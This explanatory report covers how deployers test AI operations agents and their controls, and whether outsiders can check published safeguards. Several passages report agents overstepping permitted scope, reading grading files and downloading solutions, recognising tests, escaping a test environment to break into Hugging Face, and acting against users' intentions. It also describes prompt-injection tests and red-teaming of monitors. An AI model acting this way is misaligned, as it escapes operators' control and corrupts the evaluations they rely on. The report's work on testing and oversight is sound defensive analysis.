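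Software and configuration usually have a version history, so operators can undo a faulty change by rolling back to the last version that worked. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that this becomes risky when changes arrive quickly. If 30 other changes followed an agent's faulty one before anyone noticed, rolling back also removes those 30, and one of them may have fixed a security hole.

They recommend feature flags, which are switches that turn off one part of a program without replacing the rest. A team has to add the flags before a problem occurs. They also propose fixing forward, where an AI tool writes and deploys a small correction on top of the current version. Fixing forward keeps the other 30 changes, but a model has to write another production change under time pressure. The correction should go through the same gate and staged rollout as the change it repairs, and engineers can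 make time for this by switching off the faulty part first.

### Actions that nobody can undo

Restoring a backup cannot retrieve customer data that an agent has sent to an outsider, or undo a false message about a cancelled order that a customer has already read. The deployer can replace a leaked password, ask a bank to return a payment and tell the people affected, but these steps only reduce the harm.

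Delaying some of these actions lets an engineer cancel them before they take effect, instead of having to undo them afterward. For example, a mail service can hold an agent's messages for ten minutes, and a payment system can collect the agent's payments and release them in the afternoon. The delay helps only if a person or program checks the queue during that time.

Other actions can't be delayed, such as giving a caller access to an account during an emergency. A deployer that chooses to permit such actions can only limit the potential harm, by allowing one at a time and restricting how much each can expose.

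## Testing the agent and its controls

Before an agent gets write access to a live system, the deployer needs to know how often it proposes wrong actions and whether the controls stop them. The deployer tests the agent by giving it realistic incidents and counting its mistakes. The controls need a different test, in which someone deliberately submits bad requests and checks that they have no effect.

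### Why a careful agent proves little about its controls

Suppose the inventory agent works through 1,000 test incidents and proposes one harmful action, which the policy gate refuses. The agent did well, but the test gave the gate only one harmful action to refuse. If the agent had proposed none, the result would have been the same with the gate switched off.

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) put ten automated methods in charge of a live copy of an online application, with a policy layer checking every change. No method attempted a forbidden operation, such as deleting the whole environment. This is reassuring about the methods, but it does not show whether the policy layer would have stopped a deletion.

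Limited permissions don't guarantee that an agent stays within its task. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) gave agents narrow access to broken business software. In 448 of 1,948 failed runs, the agent changed a setting that the task did not allow it to change. The permissions allowed these changes, and only a check after the run caught them.

A script is usually better than a model for testing controls. It can send the exact forbidden call from the agent's sandbox, with the agent's credential, as often as the tester likes. A model might decline to make the call, and then the tester wouldn't learn whether the control blocks it.

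A sensible order starts with tests that can't harm anything. The deployer replays past incidents, runs the agent alongside engineers without letting it act, deliberately breaks a replica of the system, and tries to produce every forbidden effect. The deployer gives the agent write access only after these tests, and does so gradually.

### Replaying past incidents

In a replay, the agent receives the alerts, logs and metrics from an old incident and proposes a repair, which the deployer compares with the one that worked. The replayed data has to end when the alert fires, because later data may include engineers discussing the cause. The agent's memory must also not contain the incident report.

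Google evaluates its agents largely this way. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a tool that reconstructs what engineers did from chat messages, incident notes and typed commands. The resulting data is graded gold, silver or bronze. Human experts verify the gold data. Software labels the silver data, and Google calibrates those labels against the gold data and requires a minimum quality. Software also labels the bronze data, using rules of thumb.

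The grades matter because wrong labels distort the score. Suppose 10% of the bronze labels are wrong and the agent's repair matches the label in 90% of incidents. The agent's true accuracy could be as low as 80%, if it makes the same mistakes as the labelling software, or as high as 100%, if its repair differs from the label only where the label is wrong and is correct each time. Google therefore has people review a varied sample of incidents and uses the results to estimate the agent's true accuracy.

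Google's system collects gold data with little work from engineers. When an engineer declares an incident mitigated, the system suggests what the exact repair was, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects the suggestion. However, a tired engineer may accept a plausible mistake, which would then enter the data that everything else depends on.

Every night, Google tests its agents on a changing set of recent incidents and uses the results to decide whether to release new versions. A language model grades the agent's reasoning, investigation and tool calls against those of experts. Ordinary software scores the final action, which has to match the gold data exactly. For a rollback, the agent has to name the program and the version, not just say "roll back".

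Google reports this score as precision and recall. Suppose an agent proposes a repair in 60 of 100 incidents and passes the other 40 to an engineer. If 57 of those repairs are correct, its precision is 57 out of 60, or 95%. Its recall is 57 out of the 100 incidents, or 57%, assuming every incident had a correct repair. Precision matters more for an agent that acts alone, since an engineer can still handle the incidents it passes on. Google has not published either figure for its agents.

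Exact scoring has drawbacks too. It marks a different but equally good repair as wrong, and it treats restarting a healthy test server and draining the wrong data centre as equal errors. A deployer should also score how much damage each wrong action would have done. The nightly runs score only what the agent proposes, so they don't test whether Actus, the service that carries out the changes, would reject a bad proposal.

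Model graders seem reliable when the question is narrow and the answer is known. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) had a model grade each diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions, and it agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100. Judging intent is harder. When Fu and colleagues asked models whether agents had tried to cheat, the models in some cases agreed poorly with one another.

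Replay also cannot show what happens after the agent acts. In Clark and colleagues' live tests, agents that began with a wrong diagnosis still repaired the fault 22% to 62% of the time, partly by trying something and watching the result. A replay would have missed those recoveries and any damage the agents did.

### Running in shadow mode

In shadow mode, the agent receives live alerts and records what it would do, while engineers handle the incidents as usual. The engineers shouldn't see its proposals until they have finished, or a comparison of their actions with the proposals will partly measure the agent's influence on them. The deployer can also send each proposal to the policy gate in a mode that only logs its decisions, to find out how often the gate would have blocked a good repair.

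Once an engineer acts, however, the agent is responding to the results of the engineer's action rather than its own, so only its first proposed change is a fair test. A month may also pass without a serious outage.

Because a shadow agent reads live data, the deployer has to test its read-only credential and egress limits before the agent starts. Some commands that appear only to read data can also do damage. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to recover a database from its write-ahead log, a file of recent changes not yet in the main database file. Opening the database can make it discard that log. With 13 of the 18 combinations of agent software and model, the agent did this kind of damage in at least one run while it was still diagnosing the fault. A truly read-only credential would prevent this, but telling an agent with a general command line to only look would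 not.

### Injecting faults in a replica

A replica lets the agent make changes and the deployer see their effects. Clark and colleagues recommend injecting real defects instead of symptoms. A wrong port number in a configuration file gives the agent something to find and fix, but if a tester slows the network with a special tool, the only real repair is to switch the tool off.

They also recommend adding unrelated disturbances, such as a program that crashes and recovers by itself. These disturbances made every agent they tested less accurate at diagnosis. Claude Code's rate of correct diagnoses fell from 72.6% to 62.6%. The agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly, and some found evidence of the real fault but ignored it.

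A cleared alert is weak evidence that a repair worked. According to Clark and colleagues, a loop that restarts everything can pass 8 of the 18 repair problems in ITBench, an older benchmark, without fixing the defect. To test a repair, Fu and colleagues send new traffic, restart the repaired service, and check that protected data and settings are intact. They also confirm that the correct repair passes these tests and that doing nothing fails them.

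The tester should break the agent's own tools as well, since many of the documented failures began with an obstacle. Useful cases include:

- The logging service stops after the third of five safety checks, as it did at Microsoft.
- A health check returns yesterday's result, or two monitoring systems disagree.
- The agent's credential expires halfway through a repair.
- A tool makes a change but reports a timeout, so the agent may make it again.
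- The alert is false and the right action is to do nothing.

In the first two cases, the agent should stop and call an engineer. False alarms are easy to overlook. Of the 13 benchmarks that Fu and colleagues compare, including their own, only one fully covers cases where the correct action is to change nothing, and another partly covers them.

This stage should also test how the agent responds to hostile text. The tester plants instructions, such as a request to restart the payment service or send a fake customer record to a test address, in a ticket, a log line, a runbook and a tool's reply. The wording should vary, because a model that ignores one phrase may follow another. Even if the agent ignores every instruction, the tester should have a script make the requested calls to find out what would happen if a future attack worked.

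### Attempting every forbidden effect

Blocking one command may leave other routes to the same effect open. The tester should therefore list the forbidden effects, such as "the payment service restarts" or "customer records leave the network", then identify and test every route to each one, including requests to other agents.

A test passes only if the target is unchanged. An error message isn't enough, since the service may have carried out the action before reporting the error. The tester should also confirm that permitted actions still work, because a gate that refuses everything would pass all 30 tests. The tester then needs to repeat the tests with the policy engine stopped, the approval service unreachable and two requests arriving at once.

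The agent under test should not write these tests, because they could share its blind spots. Papapanagiotou and colleagues separate the AI that writes code from the AI that writes its tests for the same reason.

Microsoft's engineers ask five questions when they review an agent platform, and these make a good checklist. The safe answer to the first two is "no", and the answer to the third is a list, so the rule in their post that any "no" is a failure can't be literally right.

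| Microsoft's question, shortened | Safe answer | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent inspect, change or bypass the software that controls its tools, identity, policy or credentials? | No | From the sandbox, try to read the harness's code, edit a policy, stop the gate and obtain a new credential |
| Can it reach the same effect by a route that avoids the control? | No | Attempt each forbidden effect by every route |
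| Through which paths can sensitive data enter the agent's environment or leave the system? | A complete list, with a control on each path | Plant fake secrets in logs and files, then search the prompts, memory and outgoing traffic for them |
| Can the platform trace every consequential effect to a request, its evidence and an authority? | Yes | Pick changes at random and ask someone who wasn't involved to reconstruct them from the log |
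| When evidence is missing, stale or ambiguous, does the action reliably stop being autonomous? | Yes | Remove, age and contradict each piece of evidence the action requires |

Microsoft's unfinished virtual machine checks would have failed the last test. A tester who had tried only complete evidence would have seen nothing wrong.

### Shutdown drills

A shutdown drill measures how long the deployer takes to notice a misbehaving agent and stop it. A tester could have a script in the replica use the agent's identity to delete two test files a minute, without telling the on-call engineer when it will start. If she notices after 25 minutes and the last deletion takes effect four minutes later, the script will have deleted 58 test files, as many real files as an agent working at that rate would delete in production with the same delay.

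The tester should also check that the stop command works under bad conditions. The drill can be run while the agent's platform is down, a sub-agent holds its own credential, a deployment is queued, or a database migration is half finished. Afterwards, engineers check the services' own records for calls made after the stop command and restore what the script deleted. At least one drill should be run at night, with only the people and permissions that would be available then.

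### What recent benchmarks measure

Public benchmarks give deployers a rough idea of what to expect from an operations agent before they build their own tests. Most score whether the agent completes the task, but *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures whether it stays within the task. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, gives agents routine jobs, such as deleting an old code branch or restarting a service, and varies how clearly the instruction states the action, the target and what is at stake.

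| Benchmark | Design | Best result | Does it measure unsafe actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SREGym, by Clark and colleagues | 90 problems on live cloud applications, with or without unrelated disturbances | 78.5% of runs repaired the fault | No |
| Incident-Arena, by Fu and colleagues | 20 repairs on live business applications, 3,000 runs | 64.3% of runs passed | Yes, a run fails if the agent leaves its permitted scope or damages protected data |
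| SRE-Marathon, by Tian and colleagues | About 60 overlapping faults in a 90-minute run | 41.3 points out of 100 | Yes, it counts changes outside the incident's scope and attempts at forbidden operations |
| InfraBench, by Gao and colleagues | 12 infrastructure tasks, three attempts each | 77.8% of attempts were perfect | Partly, through checks for damage and a model's later review of the commands |
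| UnderSpecBench, by Ji and colleagues | 69 tasks, each with 32 versions of the instruction | 36.8% of runs did the right thing and nothing more | Yes, it counts wrong targets and excessive actions |

The scores are not comparable because the tasks and models differ. The unsafe actions are more informative. In UnderSpecBench, agents acted on the wrong target or did more than they should have in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, depending on the agent. The paper's headline figure of 55.8% to 67.8% excludes runs in which the agent took no action.

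When agents acted, 67.9% of runs were safe if the instruction identified the target exactly, compared with 8.6% if the reference was vaguest. Agents acted about as often when a mistake would affect a shared or production system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). Ji and colleagues used mostly small models and turned confirmations off, so a stronger model that has to ask for confirmation should do less damage. Still, a deployer can't assume that an agent will be more careful on a production system.

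SRE-Marathon is a stress test with about six faults active at a time. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults, partly because each lasted only four to twelve minutes. For one agent, 34.9% of interventions fell outside the scope of the incident it was supposed to fix. One method left users with 50% more disruption than if nobody had intervened. A set of fixed rules with no language model came second overall, which supports trying a script first. The agents ran on two low-cost models, so these results may understate what the best current models can do.

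In Incident-Arena, agents carried out every step of the reference repair in 1,638 runs, but only 59% of those runs passed. In 329 of them, the agent failed a safety check, for example by fixing a limit on database connections and then raising it too far. This is a good reason to withdraw the agent's write permission once independent checks confirm the repair. Letting the models reason for longer raised the pass rate only from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the cost more than doubled.

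InfraBench also found that agents left work unfinished. They passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last, and 38.9% of those on cleaning up afterwards, although only two tasks had clean-up checks. The review flagged 27 of 16,511 commands as risky. Most were attempts to look at the grading files, but agents also deleted the data of a live database copy and switched off a security feature across a cluster. Gao and colleagues warn that the review was incomplete, so an agent with no flags isn't necessarily safe.

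Few of these tests include a human comparison. Fu and colleagues cite one, DBA-Bench, in which database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the faults, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system. *DiagDBench* (2026) adds another 454 expert-annotated database faults. None of the benchmarks can test a particular deployer's gate, credentials or stop command.

### How much a clean test run proves

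Suppose an agent completes 300 independent test runs, each with one action, and none does harm. Its true failure rate might still be above zero. If the rate is *p*, the probability of 300 clean runs is (1 − *p*)^300. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

*(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099*

After 300 clean runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is just under 1%. If the rate were higher, 300 clean runs in a row would be surprising. The test can't rule out a rate at that bound, which would mean about 100 failures in 10,000 actions. The bound is approximately 3/*n* for *n* clean runs, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000. A single failure in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%.

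This calculation assumes that the runs are independent, and they often aren't. A tester might reach 300 by running 30 incidents ten times each. If the agent always succeeds or always fails on a given incident, the repeats add nothing and the tester has only 30 results, which puts the upper bound near 10%. Cases in between follow a standard formula for the effective number of runs:

*effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)*

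Here *m* is the number of repeats per incident and *ρ* is the correlation between them, from 0 to 1. With *ρ* = 0.5, the 300 runs provide about as much information as 55 independent runs, and the upper bound is roughly 5%.

Fu and colleagues ran 480 trials at each of five reasoning settings, but on only 20 tasks. They measured a gain of 4.6 percentage points from the lowest setting to the highest. When they accounted for the choice of tasks, the true difference could have ranged from a loss of 4.8 points to a gain of 13.8.

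Failures can cluster in production too. An agent with a 1% failure rate may work perfectly for months and then make 100 wrong changes in one night because a new naming scheme misleads it every time. Its average failure rate would still be 1%, but the damage would be much harder to repair than if the failures were spread out.

The bound applies only to incidents like those in the test, so the result is weaker still when conditions change. In Clark and colleagues' study, an agent called Stratus correctly diagnosed and repaired 63.7% of problems from older benchmarks, but only 17.9% of those involving new kinds of failure, such as disk errors.

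Multiplying the agent's error rate by the rate at which the controls miss an error gives the correct combined rate only if the two are unrelated, and a failed logging service can make both worse. Suppose tools work 99% of the time. While they work, one in 1,000 of the agent's proposed actions is harmful, and the gate misses 1% of the harmful ones. When tools fail, 20% of its proposed actions are harmful, and the gate misses half of those. Multiplying the overall averages predicts that about four harmful actions will get past the gate per 100,000 proposed. The actual number is about 101, nearly all of them while tools are failing. The deployer therefore has to test the agent and the gate together while tools are failing.

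The number of runs matters less when a control is a fixed rule. A gate that refuses a command once will probably refuse the same command 300 times, and the repeats don't test any other route. Tests of such a control are better judged by how many combinations of effect, route and failure they cover. A control that relies on a model's judgement needs both this coverage and many runs.

### What an evaluation should report

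A single success rate hides most of what a deployer needs for a decision about access. A useful report would include:

- the number of different incidents, and how often each was repeated
- the share of wrong proposals, sorted by the damage they would have done
- the number of harmful actions that took effect despite the controls
- the forbidden effects and routes that the testers tried, and any they left out
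- how often the controls blocked a correct repair
- how often the agent stopped and asked when evidence was missing
- whether repairs survived a restart, and whether users were better off than with no intervention
- the time taken to notice and stop a misbehaving agent
- the versions of the model, prompts, harness, tools and policies

Test results should always give the number of harmful actions the agent proposed alongside the number that took effect. If none took effect, the controls may have stopped 40 harmful proposals, or the agent may never have made one. Only the first case is evidence that the controls work.

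### When to test again

A new model can change an agent's behaviour a great deal. In InfraBench, Claude Code scored between 52.6% and 89.2% depending on the model. The harness also matters: when Ji and colleagues ran the same small OpenAI model in two harnesses, it asked the user a question in 31.8% of runs in one and 10.5% in the other. After changing the model or the harness, the deployer should repeat the tests of the agent. It should also repeat the attempts to cause forbidden effects, using the new agent itself, because a more capable model may find a route that the testers didn't think of.

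After a tool, permission or policy is added, it is mainly the controls that need new tests, because the agent may now be able to cause a known effect in a new way. Changes to shared memory, or to the system the agent manages, can also make earlier test results unreliable. Some changes happen without notice. Microsoft, for example, found that a connected server could expand what it offered after it was approved. Before each session, the deployer can compare the current tools and versions with the tested ones and limit the agent to read-only access if anything differs. Regular tests on recent incidents, like Google's nightly runs, can catch gradual changes.

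### Widening access in steps

After these tests, the agent can begin with one kind of write on one service, with an engineer approving each change. The deployer should decide in advance what evidence will justify the next step, because otherwise a few good weeks may seem like enough. For example, the deployer might allow unattended restarts of the inventory service after 300 correct proposals from separate incidents, no open gaps in the controls and a successful night-time drill.

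Whether 300 tests are enough depends on how much harm the action could do. An upper bound of 1% may be acceptable for restarting one of ten copies, but not for deleting records. Each new kind of action needs its own tests, because success with restarts is little evidence that the agent can handle deletions. If a harmful action takes effect or someone finds a way around a control, the agent should return to read-only access until the deployer has fixed the cause and repeated the relevant tests.

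### Agents that recognise a test

Test results can mislead if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Fu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished tests from real use with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently, but because it might, good behaviour in a replica is weaker evidence of how it will behave in production.

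Fu and colleagues try to make their tests less obviously tests by using real applications and continuous traffic, and by stripping the instructions of formatting and phrases that sound like AI writing. A deployer can also compare the agent's behaviour in the replica with its behaviour in shadow mode, where the alerts are real. A large difference would be a warning sign, although it could also come from differences in the incidents.

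Agents can also exploit the test directly. In InfraBench, one agent ran the grading script and read the files that held its scores, and another twice downloaded the published solution. The grader and the answers must therefore be out of the agent's reach. Scripted tests of the controls avoid much of this problem because they involve no model that could recognise the test.

### Containing the test environment

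A test that encourages an agent to fail can do damage if the agent can escape the test environment. In an early version of Incident-Arena, an agent exploited a flaw and ran its own code on the machine that graded it. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cyber security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Replicas are risky because engineers often build them by copying production, including its passwords and the addresses of live services. An agent that tries to delete the test database may then delete the real one. The replica should have its own cloud account, invented customer data and new credentials that production systems reject. Fu and colleagues also send all outgoing traffic through a proxy that allows connections only to model providers and software package servers once the agent starts.

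The deployer should check these barriers with a script before the first agent runs, and keep a stop command that works from outside the replica. Tests with hostile text need particular care because they are meant to make the agent misbehave. Any address in a planted instruction should belong to the tester, and any secret should be fake.

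## Whether publishing safeguard criteria lets outsiders check them

A deployer can test its agent thoroughly and still struggle to convince a customer, who cannot see the gate, the logs or the test results. Publishing the safeguard criteria is supposed to help, because outsiders could then check whether the deployer meets them. That works only if four premises hold:

- The criteria are specific enough that the deployer can fail them.
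- Outsiders can see whether the deployer meets them.
- The people who check are independent of the deployer.
- They may report what they find, including failures.

Publishing the criteria can satisfy only the first premise. The other three depend on how much access the deployer grants, who pays the checkers, and what the checkers may say under their agreement.

### Whether the criteria are specific enough to fail

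After the Cost Explorer outage, Amazon announced "mandatory peer review for production access". The Stack pointed out that Amazon's reply to the Financial Times did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by an agent. The rule might require a colleague to approve every session in which an engineer lets Kiro use her role, or it might only require a colleague to approve the engineer's access once, after which Kiro could use it for months. Amazon could truthfully describe even the weaker rule as mandatory peer review.

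A company can write a safeguard rule precisely enough to check. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers the reports OpenAI sends when it finds security flaws in other organisations' software. If an automated system found the flaw, a security engineer reviews the report before it goes out. If a security engineer found it, a second one reviews the report. Anyone with access to the records could find a report that broke this rule.

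Google and Microsoft have published far more than Amazon about how they control their operations agents, but outsiders can check only some of it.

| Publication | One criterion in it | What an outsider can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's reply | A peer reviews production access | Nothing | Who counts as a peer, and whether the rule covers agents |
| Google's white paper | Every system built for agents supports a dry run | Whether the published rules fit together | Whether Google follows them, and the success rate an agent needs before it may act alone |
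| Microsoft's design account | A person approves every write, and deletions are blocked | Whether the rule holds in a customer's own copy of the product | Whether it holds for the agents Microsoft uses internally |

Some of Google's rules, such as the ban on agents using their developers' standing credentials, are strict enough that a single counterexample would show they had been broken. Only people inside Google can look for one, though. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that recording an agent's reasoning and actions makes every autonomous decision "fully auditable", but they don't offer the records to an outside auditor.

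Microsoft sells Azure SRE Agent, so a customer can ask it to delete a test machine and see what it does. Microsoft also says which controls run in production and which it is piloting or still building. Its filter for secrets in tool output is not yet in production, so a customer knows not to rely on it.

### What publication achieves without any access

The Stack needed no access to Amazon's systems to criticise the peer review rule. Customers can also compare vendors' published rules and ask why one blocks deletions and another doesn't.

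A public commitment also helps outsiders notice when a company falls short. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Two months later, OpenAI announced the first four organisations that would assess its models from inside the company. One of them, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. If Altman had promised only "meaningful access", nobody could have shown that the terms fell short.

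OpenAI's spokesperson answered the critics in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), saying that there are no standards yet for assessments of this kind and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. Altman could therefore still keep his promise, but the November terms don't fulfil it.

In NPR's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026), OpenAI says that decisions about AI development should draw on evidence that people outside AI companies "can examine for themselves".

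### Whether publication helps attackers

Attackers can also use published safeguards to learn what they have to get around. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic gives this as one reason for not making everything public. The other is to protect trade secrets, such as details of training and computing power.

The first concern has a well-known answer. In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Spies will eventually get hold of the manual, and an army can replace a key much faster than a whole system.

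The same reasoning applies to a rule that every deletion needs a second person's approval. Reading the rule doesn't help an attacker much if the gate refuses every deletion without an approval. It may help him if the rule covers only one of three ways to delete a record, but a persistent attacker, or an agent trying to finish its task, could find that gap anyway.

Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't justify publishing everything. Some controls, such as fake credentials planted to expose an intruder, work only while they are secret. A classifier that judges an agent's actions is easier to evade if an attacker knows its exact instructions, because the attacker can try thousands of phrasings on a copy until one gets through. Publishing the names of the people who approve deletions would help an attacker choose whom to deceive.

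Flaws that a company hasn't yet fixed are another exception. OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* requires outside testers to keep a flaw's details confidential until the company authorises their release, which it aims to do within 90 days. This gives engineers time to fix the flaw, but it also lets the company being tested decide when the public hears about it.

A deployer can therefore usually publish its rules and the general design of its controls while keeping secret its keys, decoys, alert thresholds, approvers' names and unfixed flaws. The principle doesn't settle whether a deployer should reveal trade secrets or whether a published description is true.

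### Selective disclosure and compliance on paper

A company can publish only the safeguard criteria it meets, and it can be equally selective about which incidents it discloses. Amazon reviews its failures through an internal process called Correction of Error, but it publishes only about one full post-mortem a year, according to The Stack.

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models. Two months later, California sued the company, and the state's attorney general said that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The figure of 80 is an allegation in a lawsuit, and the state may define an incident differently from OpenAI. But someone who read only OpenAI's six reports could not tell what share of all such cases they covered.

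A deployer can reduce this problem by publishing the total number of incidents in a period, its definition of an incident and how it chose which ones to describe. An outside count also helps. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, documented 44 incidents at several large developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

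A company can also meet a criterion while defeating its purpose. To satisfy the deletion rule, a team could appoint an approver who accepts every request. Or it could have the agent move records to a folder that automatically empties after a day, and label the move as archiving.

Weedon (2025) raises the same concern about adversarial testing in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*. She fears that such testing may mainly satisfy outsiders' demand for a ritual of accountability. Her example is a competition in which OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for new vulnerabilities in two of its models. It was unclear which vulnerabilities OpenAI already knew about, or whether it had dealt with them.

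David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in 2026. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi quotes him as arguing that the problem lies deeper than specific rules or new laws, in the companies' culture. thezvi adds that people determined to get around rules will manage it, but still wants rules and laws. To judge culture, outsiders need evidence of what people do when a rule is inconvenient, and a company's published criteria don't supply that.

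### One criterion and four kinds of evidence

Suppose an online shop publishes the criterion "every deletion needs a second person's approval". A bank that handles the shop's payments wants to know whether the criterion holds for an agent that cleans up old records. The bank could look at the published text, the configuration, the logs or the result of a live test.

The published text shows what the shop has promised, and the bank can hold the shop to that promise if it is in their contract. The text provides no evidence about the shop's systems. Its wording is also ambiguous. If an engineer asks the agent for a deletion and then approves it herself, the shop might count her and the agent as two parties, although only one person was involved. A better version would require approval from a person who did not request the deletion, and would cover automatic expiry and direct database commands.

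**Configuration.** The shop's policy might contain this rule, written in Cedar:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"delete", resource)
unless {
  context has approver &&
  context.approver != context.requester
};
```

The rule forbids any deletion unless the request names an approver other than the requester, so the engineer can't approve her own request. But it doesn't require the approver to be a person, so another agent could approve it. The bank would not have learned this from the published text. The configuration shows what the gate should do at the time of the inspection, if production uses that version. The inspector still has to look for deletions that never reach the gate, such as a storage setting that removes files after 30 days.

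An inspector can use logs to establish what happened over a period, if the logs are complete. The inspector should start from the storage service's own list of deletions and look for a matching approval for each, because starting from the approvals would miss any deletion made without approval.

Suppose the service recorded 400 deletions in a quarter, two of them without approval. If the inspector checks 25 at random, the probability of missing both is

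*(375 / 400) × (374 / 399) ≈ 0.88*

A small sample would therefore probably make the shop look fully compliant, but a program that matches all 400 deletions to approvals would find both exceptions. The logs can also suggest how carefully people review requests. If the typical approval came four seconds after the request, the approver probably didn't read much. A clean log could still mean only that nobody attempted an unapproved deletion that quarter.

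In a live test, the inspector creates a harmless record and sends four deletion requests with the agent's credential. One has no approval, one names the requester as approver, one uses an expired approval, and one arrives while the approval service is down. If the record survives all four, the gate refuses those requests by that route on that day. The test cannot show what happened last quarter. To find out whether approvers review requests carefully, the inspector could add an obviously wrong request to delete a dummy record and see whether anyone rejects it.

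Skilled testers can also find flaws that look harmless in the design. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. The testers found two previously unknown vulnerabilities but at first thought the product's other protections made them useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time.

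The text is the only one of the four kinds of evidence that the bank can get without the shop's cooperation. The shop has good reasons not to publish the rest, because its logs may contain customers' names and its configuration may reveal a gap. The shop could instead publish the criterion and let an assessor inspect the other evidence in confidence.

### Confidential inspection against public criteria

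Many service companies already have their ordinary security controls checked in a SOC 2 audit, in which an accounting firm examines the controls against criteria that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over a period of months. Companies usually show the full report only to customers who agree to keep it confidential.

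For the deletion rule, a Type 1 report would be roughly like inspecting the configuration, and a Type 2 report would add evidence from the logs. Neither necessarily includes an attempt to break the rule. The company also decides which systems the audit covers, so the bank should check that the agent, its credentials and its gate are included.

METR wants outsiders to have much deeper access to AI developers. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR proposed in July 2026 that developers keep a systematic record of such incidents and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. These researchers could run the models involved and analyse their training data. In October, METR added that outside experimenters should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions (quoted in Mother Jones, *OpenAI's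 "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). With that access, they could test a company's explanation for an incident instead of only reading it.

METR's staff have also tested controls on agents directly. METR lists two exercises from 2026 in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking the systems that AI developers use to monitor their internal agents. One METR employee did this at Anthropic, and another did it at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. This suggests outside testing can help even companies with large security teams, although two cases are too few to predict what it would find elsewhere.

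Confidential inspection also creates a risk, because an assessor with secrets from several companies is an attractive target. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic let their assessors see

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Transluce, METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, which studies how AI models work internally. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its part as four months of work by six people. A month earlier, Anthropic had given six METR staff laptops, desks and access to internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

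| Assessor and company | What it examines | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or controls, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI selects the employees it may speak to |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
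| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It has six weeks, and OpenAI decides on each request for more access |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | It cannot see customer data, legal advice or, in general, model architecture |

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's programme but notes that none of the four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. The assessors may learn a great deal about OpenAI's models, but outsiders still won't know whether its staff keep to the published criteria. METR's agreement with Anthropic is more useful for that purpose because it covers the company's practices.

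The rules on talking to staff also limit what assessors can discover. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees help assessors find their blind spots. She also objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal chat. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

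Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also objected to the terms, according to thezvi. They had been closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and they argue that the arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. They have inside knowledge of the company but are in a dispute with it. Mother Jones, which makes similar criticisms, discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright.

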